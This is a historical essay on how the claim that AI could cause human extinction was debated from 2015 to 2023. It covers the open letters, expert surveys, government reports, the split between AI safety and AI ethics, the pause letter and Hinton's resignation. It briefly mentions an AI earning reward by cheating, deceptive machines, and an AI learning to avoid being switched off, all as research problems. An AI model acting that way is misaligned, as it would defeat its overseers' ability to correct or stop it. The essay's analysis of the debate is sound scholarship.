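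The Guardian described the proposed ban accurately, but reminded readers that Musk and Hawking had called AI "our biggest existential threat" and said that it could end the human race. Because the same famous people had signed both letters, reporters could easily add their older quotations, and the letters took on a meaning that their texts did not have. In 2018 The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence*, a think tank's comment on a parliamentary report, likewise cited Hawking, Musk and Gates as people who feared superintelligent machines, and added that a dozen AI experts had signed too. A signature on either 2015 letter is poor evidence that an expert expected extinction, or even thought it likely enough to worry about.

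### "Overpopulation on Mars"

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told a technology conference in California that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. There might one day be too many people on Mars, he said, but nobody had landed there yet, so he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Ng doubted that such work could be useful yet, but he did not say that the danger was impossible. Russell answered in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

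The next reply came in September 2016, when a panel of 17 experts published the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project at Stanford University. The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines with long-term goals of their own. But it was considering life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and Bostrom had written that it was no part of his argument that people were "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". The panel's finding was therefore a fair correction to some newspaper coverage but did little to answer Bostrom's book.

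Others attacked the credentials of the people giving the warnings. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and should be regulated early. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied in an interview that people like Hawking and Martin Rees "share a common thread, in that: they don't work in AI themselves". This was boundary-work against the famous scientists. Brooks also argued that regulating AI then was pointless because nobody could say which current activity the rules should change. This second argument is the better one, and it does not depend on anyone's credentials. The first does not apply to Russell, who gave warnings and worked in AI.

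In 2018 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, published an essay on the dangers of AI in The Atlantic. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis by Galanos (2023), collects some of the responses. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, asked Kissinger, "do you want to hear my thoughts about the Vietnam War?" LeCun suggested that people used to holding power worried about machines taking over because taking over was their own job. He also said that serious scientists avoid speculative predictions to protect their credibility, and he saw nothing wrong with that. If LeCun was right about why scientists avoid such predictions, most AI researchers' silence is weak evidence of their opinions, because some may have been caught in the reputation trap that Huw Price had described.

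AI researchers had a further reason to dislike dramatic claims. In the 1970s and again around 1990, excitement about AI had ended in disappointment and funders had withdrawn. Researchers call these periods "AI winters", and LeCun warned in 2015 that hype could bring on another. In a later talk, Galanos said that researchers in symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming machines with explicit rules, often criticised extinction warnings partly because they remembered these winters. The risk of another winter gives critics an interest in playing the danger down, just as the institutes that study the danger have an interest in playing it up, but neither interest is evidence about whether the danger is real.

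### The quarrel over surveys

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had already surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. They sent questions to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 answered.

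Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent put the chance at 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The most-cited authors gave 2050 and 2070. The survey then asked everyone to assume that such a machine would exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These are the average answers:

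| Long-run effect on humanity | All respondents (170) | Most-cited authors (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 8% |

The people from the Oxford conferences raised the 18% in the left-hand column considerably, because they were the largest group and gave catastrophe an average probability of 24%. People who travel to a conference on general AI are likely to take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do. Galanos (2019), in *AI hype and experts*, called the data behind Bostrom's book "suspicious" as evidence of expertise. That criticism is reasonable for the combined figures but applies less to the most-cited authors, who were chosen without regard to their views on the subject. However, only 29 of those 100 replied, and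 those who found the questions silly may have been the least likely to reply.

In September 2016 Etzioni published his own survey in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to the researchers honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and asked when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

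Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in that survey. On 2 November he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous, and had then assumed that anyone who expected it to be more than 25 years away could not regard it as a threat. By that reasoning, they said, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They noted that the headline could equally well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. The dates in the two surveys were also compatible, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents had put even the easier milestone more than 25 years away.

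They also gave a historical example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong when predicting that something will not happen, though one could just as easily list inventions that experts expected but that never came.

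Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey, but they overstated what Bostrom's had shown. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 responded, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. An outcome that is bad on balance is also much less severe than extinction, which is why the most-cited researchers gave only 8% to existential catastrophe. Still, 8% is a large probability for the end of humanity, and it is inconsistent with a headline saying that experts see no threat. Both surveys were small, and much larger ones followed, especially after 2023.

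Etzioni replied on the same day. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He conceded more to Inverse, an online magazine, saying that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over a period of 50 or 100 years. A forum thread about one of his articles pointed out that he had co-written an early paper on making AI systems safe in 1994. Both sides therefore believed that superintelligence was probably decades away and could be dangerous. Whether anyone should work on the problem now remained open, and neither survey had asked about it.

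### Galanos and the "expanding expert"

The fullest study of the period is *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), by the sociologist Vassilis Galanos. Galanos examined how AI came to be seen as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and whether that view had reached governments. The study puts press reports of prestigious people's public statements in chronological order, then looks for the statements' influence in policy documents from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

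The central figure in this account is the "expanding expert". In the later thesis, Galanos defines the type as scientists who use the prestige from their own domain "to become spokespersons in other domains". Collins and Evans had mostly studied the vertical relation between scientists and the public, and Galanos wanted a term for horizontal movement between fields. Hawking is the clearest case. Musk was an entrepreneur rather than a scientist, but his fame worked in the same way.

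Galanos concluded that the warnings had affected policy documents while AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The article recommends that governments bring AI experts into policymaking, and that researchers examine the networks connecting the famous commentators with the new institutes that study future risks. The thesis notes that Bostrom had a formal role at four such institutes, and that Hawking warned of AI's catastrophic potential at the opening of one of them, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Similarly, the April 2014 article recommended an institute that three of its authors advised.

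For the thesis, Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that those who produce technical knowledge are often less certain about it than people slightly further from the work, because they know its weaknesses. This is one reason to listen to AI researchers, but they won't necessarily be reassuring, since someone who is uncertain whether a machine can be controlled may well be worried.

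Stuart Russell is the main counterexample to the claim that AI experts were absent. He co-wrote the first article, in 2014, and in 2016 he was arguing with other AI researchers in MIT Technology Review. Galanos describes him as a supporter from the technical community who allied himself with a famous outsider, and compares the alliance to the one between Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. But Russell had his own argument about machines with badly specified goals, and calling him Hawking's ally makes him secondary to Hawking, as the headlines did.

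He was not the only one. In 2015 the blog Slate Star Codex published *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a reply to a writer who had listed sceptical researchers. It names prominent AI scientists who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity, among them Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Dafoe and Russell add the earlier names of Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. These lists can't show how common the worry was, because the compilers chose people for having it, but they are enough to refute a claim that nobody in the field had it.

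A weaker version of Galanos's thesis holds up much better. Physicists and businessmen got the headlines, while AI researchers on both sides got much less attention. This gave many readers the impression that the worry came entirely from outsiders.

### What the governments wrote

The strongest documentary evidence for the other half of the thesis, that the warnings influenced policy, comes from the European Parliament. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, presented a draft report on civil law rules for robots that included the extinction risk claim. One of its recitals, which are introductory clauses without legal force, stated that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades. If people failed to prepare, this could threaten their ability to control their own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". Members removed the clause about survival before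 Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017, leaving only the
statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Most of what they kept from the draft concerned matters such as who pays when a robot causes damage.

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It describes the intelligence explosion, mentions extinction as the worst outcome, and notes that "influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to such fears. The officials wrote that general AI was at least decades away and that concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems, and fund research on the longer term. Etzioni wrote that the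 report had eased his worry about how the media presented Bostrom.

Nicola Blackwood, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened its first hearing on AI by quoting Musk on "summoning the demon" (*Oral evidence*, 2016). She also mentioned the opposite view, that general AI was decades away, and asked the computer scientist Nick Jennings where things stood. Jennings replied that AI of the kind seen in films was "an extremely long way away". Later Jim Dowd, another member, asked whether the public feared that people were creating something they might be unable to control. Philip Nelson, who spoke for the research councils, called such fears understandable and said that proper testing and regulation should allay them. The witnesses moved the discussion to testing, trust and jobs.

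The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), which followed in October, quotes "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" in its introduction. The MPs used the line about humanity's worst mistake in a passage on whether general AI is possible, but that passage omits the reason Hawking and his co-authors gave for calling it a mistake. The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field but urgent to start examining the ethical and legal questions, and it recommended a standing commission on AI. When the report came out, the committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, said AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to a press notice, WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

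The MPs' report gave more support to the institutes than to the claim about extinction risk. It presents the Oxford and Cambridge institutes as proof of Britain's "intellectual leadership" on the effects of AI, an assessment it took from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Oxford institute. The institutes had submitted joint evidence in favour of a commission like the one that examined the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. But Nesta, an innovation charity, had also proposed a commission on machine intelligence, so the MPs' recommendation can't be credited to the institutes alone.

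The MPs also included some of the technical argument in a less alarming form. In a chapter on ethics and law, they described work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on an AI system that people could interrupt repeatedly without it learning to avoid interruption. Resistance to being switched off is a step in Bostrom's argument. The committee treated it as an engineering problem, alongside biased training data and the privacy of hospital records.

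The AI researchers Jennings and Stephen Muggleton were among this inquiry's 12 witnesses, and the 67 written submissions included one from DeepMind and one on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The MPs relied on such experts for nearly everything they wrote about what AI could do.

The clearest rejection of the warnings came from the House of Lords, whose select committee on AI reported in April 2018 that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The peers said they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The Entrepreneurs Network objected the next day that the Lords might be missing "the existential risk in the room". To show that the fear was reasonable, it first named Musk, Gates and Hawking, who had died a month earlier.

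In the four cases, a legislature deleted the claim from a draft, a government described it and set it aside, one committee quoted its most famous supporter on a different point, and another committee rejected it. None of them passed a law or created a public body because of it. The documents support Galanos's finding that the warnings reached policymakers, but the warnings only got the subject mentioned. This was still a gain in legitimacy for a claim that newspapers had treated as a joke about the Terminator in 2012, since even the White House officials who saw no reason to act on it thought it needed an answer.

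Bostrom continued to be invited to speak. In July 2018 he spoke at an event in the British Parliament, directly after Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who had also given written evidence to the Lords committee. Because she spoke first, she had no chance to answer him, so she wrote on her blog about the two points in his talk that she would have corrected (Bryson, 2018).

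## 2016–2022: AI safety and AI ethics become separate fields

When Bostrom and Bryson spoke at the same event in 2018, researchers studying the dangers of AI were already dividing into an AI safety community, focused on loss of control and catastrophe, and an AI ethics community, focused on present harms and justice. Both claimed authority on the dangers of AI, so journalists and officials looking for an expert could turn to either.

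### Separate origins

AI safety needed problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, listed five in 2016: how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task; how to stop it from earning its reward by cheating; how to keep it from trying dangerous actions while it learns; how people can supervise more work than they have time to check; and how a system can cope with conditions that differ from its training. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect these problems to older fears, for example by likening cheating for reward to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines. But a researcher could work on any of the five without an opinion on extinction.

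AI ethics grew out of longer traditions of studying how algorithms affect society. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that it gained momentum when systems already in use began to cause visible harm. In one influential study, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and a co-author showed that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. Two conferences for the field, AIES and FAccT, began in 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 1,770 papers from these conferences up to July 2025.

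They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they gathered many of the field's papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Much of the field's debate takes place in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

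The two communities also disagreed about terminology, and *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists the complaints. Calling discrimination a "short-term" problem implies that the people who study it are short-sighted, and discrimination is unlikely to end soon. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that bias is not a safety matter for the people it hurts. "Ethics" is an odd name for one side when some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI belong to the other.

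Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest definition of AI safety, which is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This would include most of AI ethics, but they argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The choice of definition can affect policy. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares a 2022 White House document with a later Californian bill. Safety in the White House document includes protection from discrimination, while the bill is concerned mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses, so an AI model could meet either standard and fail the other.

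### Gebru's departure from Google

On 2 December 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives both versions. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told colleagues that she had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google was unwilling to meet them. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, but the company cut off her email before she got back.

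The dispute was about *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models. Gebru had written it with the linguist Emily Bender and others, and none of the dangers they described involved extinction. They warned that training the models took so much energy and money that rich organisations got most of the benefit, while climate change hit marginalised communities hardest. They said the models learned from collections of text too large for anyone to check for racist and sexist language. In their view, companies were also putting research effort into systems that manipulated words well, at the expense of systems that might understand them. Fluent text could also mislead people, whether or not anyone intended it. In 2017 Facebook's software had translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

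Dean said the paper ignored too much relevant research and that the authors had given Google only a day to review it. The draft had 128 references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to*, pointed out that Google used a language model in its search engine and rented out the computers on which other companies trained theirs, but he noted that many of the criticisms were old and that OpenAI had discussed some of the same problems in its own paper on GPT-3.

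The paper became famous largely because of how Google treated one of its authors. KUNC's *Google employees say scientist's ouster was unprecedented research censorship* (2020) reported that more than 200 employees had signed a protest letter by the next evening. Six days later, Kahn reported over 5,300 signatories, including more than 2,200 employees, and Google's chief executive had promised to investigate. Gebru became the best-known public voice of AI ethics. She had done respected research on bias and had worked at a company that built the systems she criticised, and many people believed that the company had punished her for that criticism.

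The episode also exposed the field's dependence on large technology companies. Bender told MIT Technology Review that many of the top experts in AI ethics worked for them because the money was there. As a tenured professor, she could speak freely, but she asked the magazine not to name the Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions.

### Donors and student groups

AI safety relied much more on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, began prioritising existential risks from AI in 2016. One of its leaders, Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised Yudkowsky's institute four years earlier, wrote at the time that working on these risks brought little status or money. The foundation therefore set out to train young people to work on them.

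*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, reported that the foundation had spent nearly half a billion dollars on this effort. Two Stanford academics, the epidemiologist Steve Luby and the historian of technology Paul Edwards, received more than $1.5 million to launch an existential risk initiative. Over about 18 months, AI safety groups appeared on some 20 campuses, including Harvard and MIT. A new fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

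The donors paid for access to talented students at famous universities, but the student groups did not always want to involve professors. Gabriel Mukobi, who announced a Stanford group in 2022, planned to "funnel" the most promising recruits into AI safety work. Because some people considered the field disreputable, he wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". The Cambridge founders had instead responded to the same problem by recruiting eminent academics. Mukobi's group still benefited from Stanford's standing, since its student-led seminar counted for course credit. After reading Bostrom's racist email, the group stopped giving away copies of *Superintelligence*.

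Edwards noticed that online comments worked as a kind of peer review, because authors revised their posts in response. But the posts bypassed academic experts, and he called the result an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

Gebru told the newspaper, "The conversation is just hijacked." Her complaint is a form of the distraction argument, which researchers later tested. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, and that both kinds of problem arose because AI systems did not behave as their programmers intended. He said others had paid too little attention to the theoretical risks, partly because people thought them speculative.

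*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that some people in AI safety deny that their side has more resources. The half-billion figure can't settle the dispute because it covers only one donor to one side. A fair comparison would include what companies, governments and universities spend on each field. The two fields published almost the same number of papers at 12 major conferences from 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics, although two of the conferences were dedicated to AI ethics.

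### How the AI safety community sustains itself

The most detailed account of the AI safety community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed presented the work while it was in progress at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. She had studied algorithmic discrimination and worked at the AI Now Institute, so her background was closer to AI ethics than to AI safety.

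Ahmed and her colleagues analysed four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice (treated as one activity), forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Eventually the student realises that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

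They mainly argue that the activities reinforce one another. Forums introduce newcomers to the arguments, and career advisers direct them to jobs where they can act on those arguments. Forecasts express the worry as numbers that members can compare, such as "P(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that advanced AI will end badly. Papers and prizes give members more work on the same questions.

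Ahmed and her colleagues attribute the community's influence largely to its members' positions in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and later in congressional offices, where donors paid for fellows. These positions also help to explain how the community survived the loss of a major donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2022 he committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his company went bankrupt that November.

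The study explains well how people come to share a belief, but it does not show whether the belief is correct. By design, it also leaves out other communities. Climate scientists and economists have mentors, prizes and favourite forecasts too, and without a comparison we can't tell how unusual AI safety is. A similar study of AI ethics would help make that comparison.

### Who writes papers with whom

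Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split between AI safety and AI ethics research. They started with 102,329 conference papers and used keyword lists, then a language model, to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each paper by its share of safety and ethics keywords, and each author by their papers. Then they linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

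Of the collaborations in this network, 83.1% were between authors on the same side. If authors from two groups of similar size had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about half. For other measures, Roytburg and Miller compared the network with versions in which a computer had shuffled the authors' labels at random:

| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
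| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

A step is one shared paper, so the first row means that chains of co-authors connect the two fields less often than chance would predict. This is decent evidence of separation. The other rows give less support than they seem to for Roytburg and Miller's conclusion that contact between the fields depends on a fragile elite, because the shuffled networks depend on the same people almost as much. Most of the concentration arises because a few authors have very many collaborators.

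The 83.1% figure has problems too. In the network, 51% of authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for each side fit the overall figure if every author counts as either safety or ethics, so the calculation apparently left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Co-authors also tend to get the same label automatically, because their shared paper's keywords help determine both labels, and shuffling the labels does not correct for this.

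Even a perfect co-authorship network would show only who works together. It would not show whether researchers read and use the other side's papers, or whether they keep to their own side out of hostility or because they have different skills. Specialists mostly write with others in their own field, and Roytburg and Miller do not compare AI safety and AI ethics with any other pair of fields. Their data start in 2020, too late to show the two fields separating, and leave out the preprints and forum posts where AI safety researchers do much of their arguing. Many of the "safety" papers are about technical reliability, so the label does not identify people who fear extinction.

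### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the fields deal with the tension between them. One is "radical confrontation", in which people try to discredit the other side. For example, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they trace to eugenics. People in AI safety object that the term lumps together distinct ideas.

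Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can be useful when it rests on careful research, because it can expose "the boundary work by which communities police legitimacy". They mean disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status and which problems deserve funding. Gieryn described scientists defending their territory against outsiders, and here AI safety and AI ethics researchers defend theirs against each other. Personal attacks and hasty posts risk driving away newcomers and anyone with mixed views.

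"Disengagement" means refusing to discuss the disagreement. Mukobi's plan to avoid unsympathetic professors nearly fits this definition, though those professors may not have worked in AI ethics.

In "compartmentalized coexistence", AI safety and AI ethics share a venue but pursue separate agendas. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both fields in its name, but Roytburg and Miller observe that its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks.

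"Critical bridging" means discussing disagreements openly while working together on shared problems. In 2023, people from both sides held informal sessions alongside FAccT and a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Beyond such conversations, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have in mind joint standards and joint tests of AI systems.

They prefer bridging, and their comparison of 3,550 titles and abstracts gives some support for this. Researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The abstracts have also become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers, though AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more similar. Large differences remain. For example, AI ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in their work, while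 AI safety researchers almost never do.

### Objections about evidence and about standing

*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* collects what each side holds against the other, with a warning that these are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. Some of the objections concern evidence, and others concern whether the opponent deserves a hearing:

| | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
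| AI ethics against AI safety | Nobody explains how AI would cause extinction, and the comparison with nuclear weapons is faulty | The movement is elitist, resembles a religion or is rooted in racism |
| AI safety against AI ethics | Critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and ignore the possibility of building autonomous agents from language models | The complaints are dumb, or are really about status |

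The extinction risk claim and the research on bias could both be right even if every objection about standing were true. A conflict of interest does give a good reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong. This applies equally to a safety researcher whose salary depends on a worried donor and to Google's judgement of Gebru's paper.

Outsiders can at least test some of the objections about evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment research needs far stricter standards because its failures could be catastrophic. Navaie examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is very small and only one person assessed it, but the lack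 of outside checking is a real weakness. It doesn't favour either side on extinction, because an unchecked paper may understate a danger as easily as exaggerate it.

The fields also disagree about what counts as evidence, which makes the two kinds of objection hard to keep apart. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both communities and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than the others did, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. Most participants came through the conference of the association that invites both fields, so the gap may well be wider among researchers who never attend. Someone who accepts only benchmark scores as evidence will think a colleague who interviews victims of a faulty system has no evidence, and may stop treating that colleague as an expert.

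Both sides also said that speaking up had damaged careers. People in AI ethics could point to Gebru. On the AI safety side, one person quoted in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* described a taboo under which "you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person" and job prospects suffer. That is very close to what Price meant by a reputation trap, and it suggests that the subject was still far from having the respectability he had sought for it in 2012.

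## 2023: the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

By early 2023 millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and rival companies were rushing to release their own chatbots. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. Over the next eleven weeks, the claim that AI could cause human extinction reached front pages through an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

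### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind both open letters of 2015, dated its new letter 22 March, and newspapers reported it a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies refused. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

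The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The signatories asked first about propaganda and lost jobs, then about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and risk losing control of civilisation. Their demands included new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI. People worried about either extinction or fake news could find a reason to sign. The institute even cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in support, though Timnit Gebru and two of her co-authors promptly criticised the letter.

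As in 2014, businessmen got the headlines. Fortune (2023) led with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, and mentioned 1,100 other names. Stuart Russell also signed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with two other researchers for their work on neural networks. Roose (2023) later noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few people at the leading AI companies had signed.

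Musk's name attracted suspicion as well as attention. He had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter, and called the idea of a plot to slow a competitor "quite hilarious".

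Some of the signatures on the pause letter were false. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the list journalists saw before publication included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The institute said that both signatures were fake and that it had tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. Other false signatories included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. The institute stopped displaying new names until its checkers could catch up. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the list, which was a serious problem because the letter's force came mainly from its signatories.

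No company paused. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

### Why people signed

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked signatories of the pause letter what they had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Many of the early signatories were researchers whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally in the weeks before publication, without consulting them on the text.

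Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

Some signatories of the pause letter signed it to attract attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Others hoped to reach the public, and Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to help. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone may lose to its competitors.

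Most interviewees worried about misinformation, fraud, unemployment, weapons and the concentration of power in a few companies. Only a few shared the institute's focus on existential risk. One was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should build it. Vardi said he took no position on whether doomsday was coming, but that people had to deal with "the clear and present danger".

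Koppel and Vardi did agree with most of the others that companies were selling systems whose inner workings nobody understood. Winfield called this "bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things". A person can hold this view without expecting anything worse than many accidents.

The sample is tiny and includes too many people from MIT, where Tegmark teaches. Signatories with reservations may also have been especially keen to explain themselves. So we can't infer from the interviews what share of all signatories feared extinction. The interviews do show that some experts will sign a letter they mostly disagree with if they think it will do some good, which makes the number of signatures a poor measure of belief. That number is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec wrote of more than 50,000 signatures within two months, while the institute's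 page shows 31,810, perhaps because its staff removed names they could not confirm.

### A founder of the field resigns

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. He was 75 and had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. MIT Sloan credits him with fundamental research on back-propagation, a method developers use to train neural networks, including those behind chatbots. It traces a network's errors back through its connections and adjusts each connection slightly.

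Hinton said he resigned so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He denied wanting to attack the company, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him saying it had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. He now believed that they would soon be much more intelligent than people, because many copies of one model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, while people have to teach one another slowly by talking and writing. Fortune (2023) reported that he compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it.

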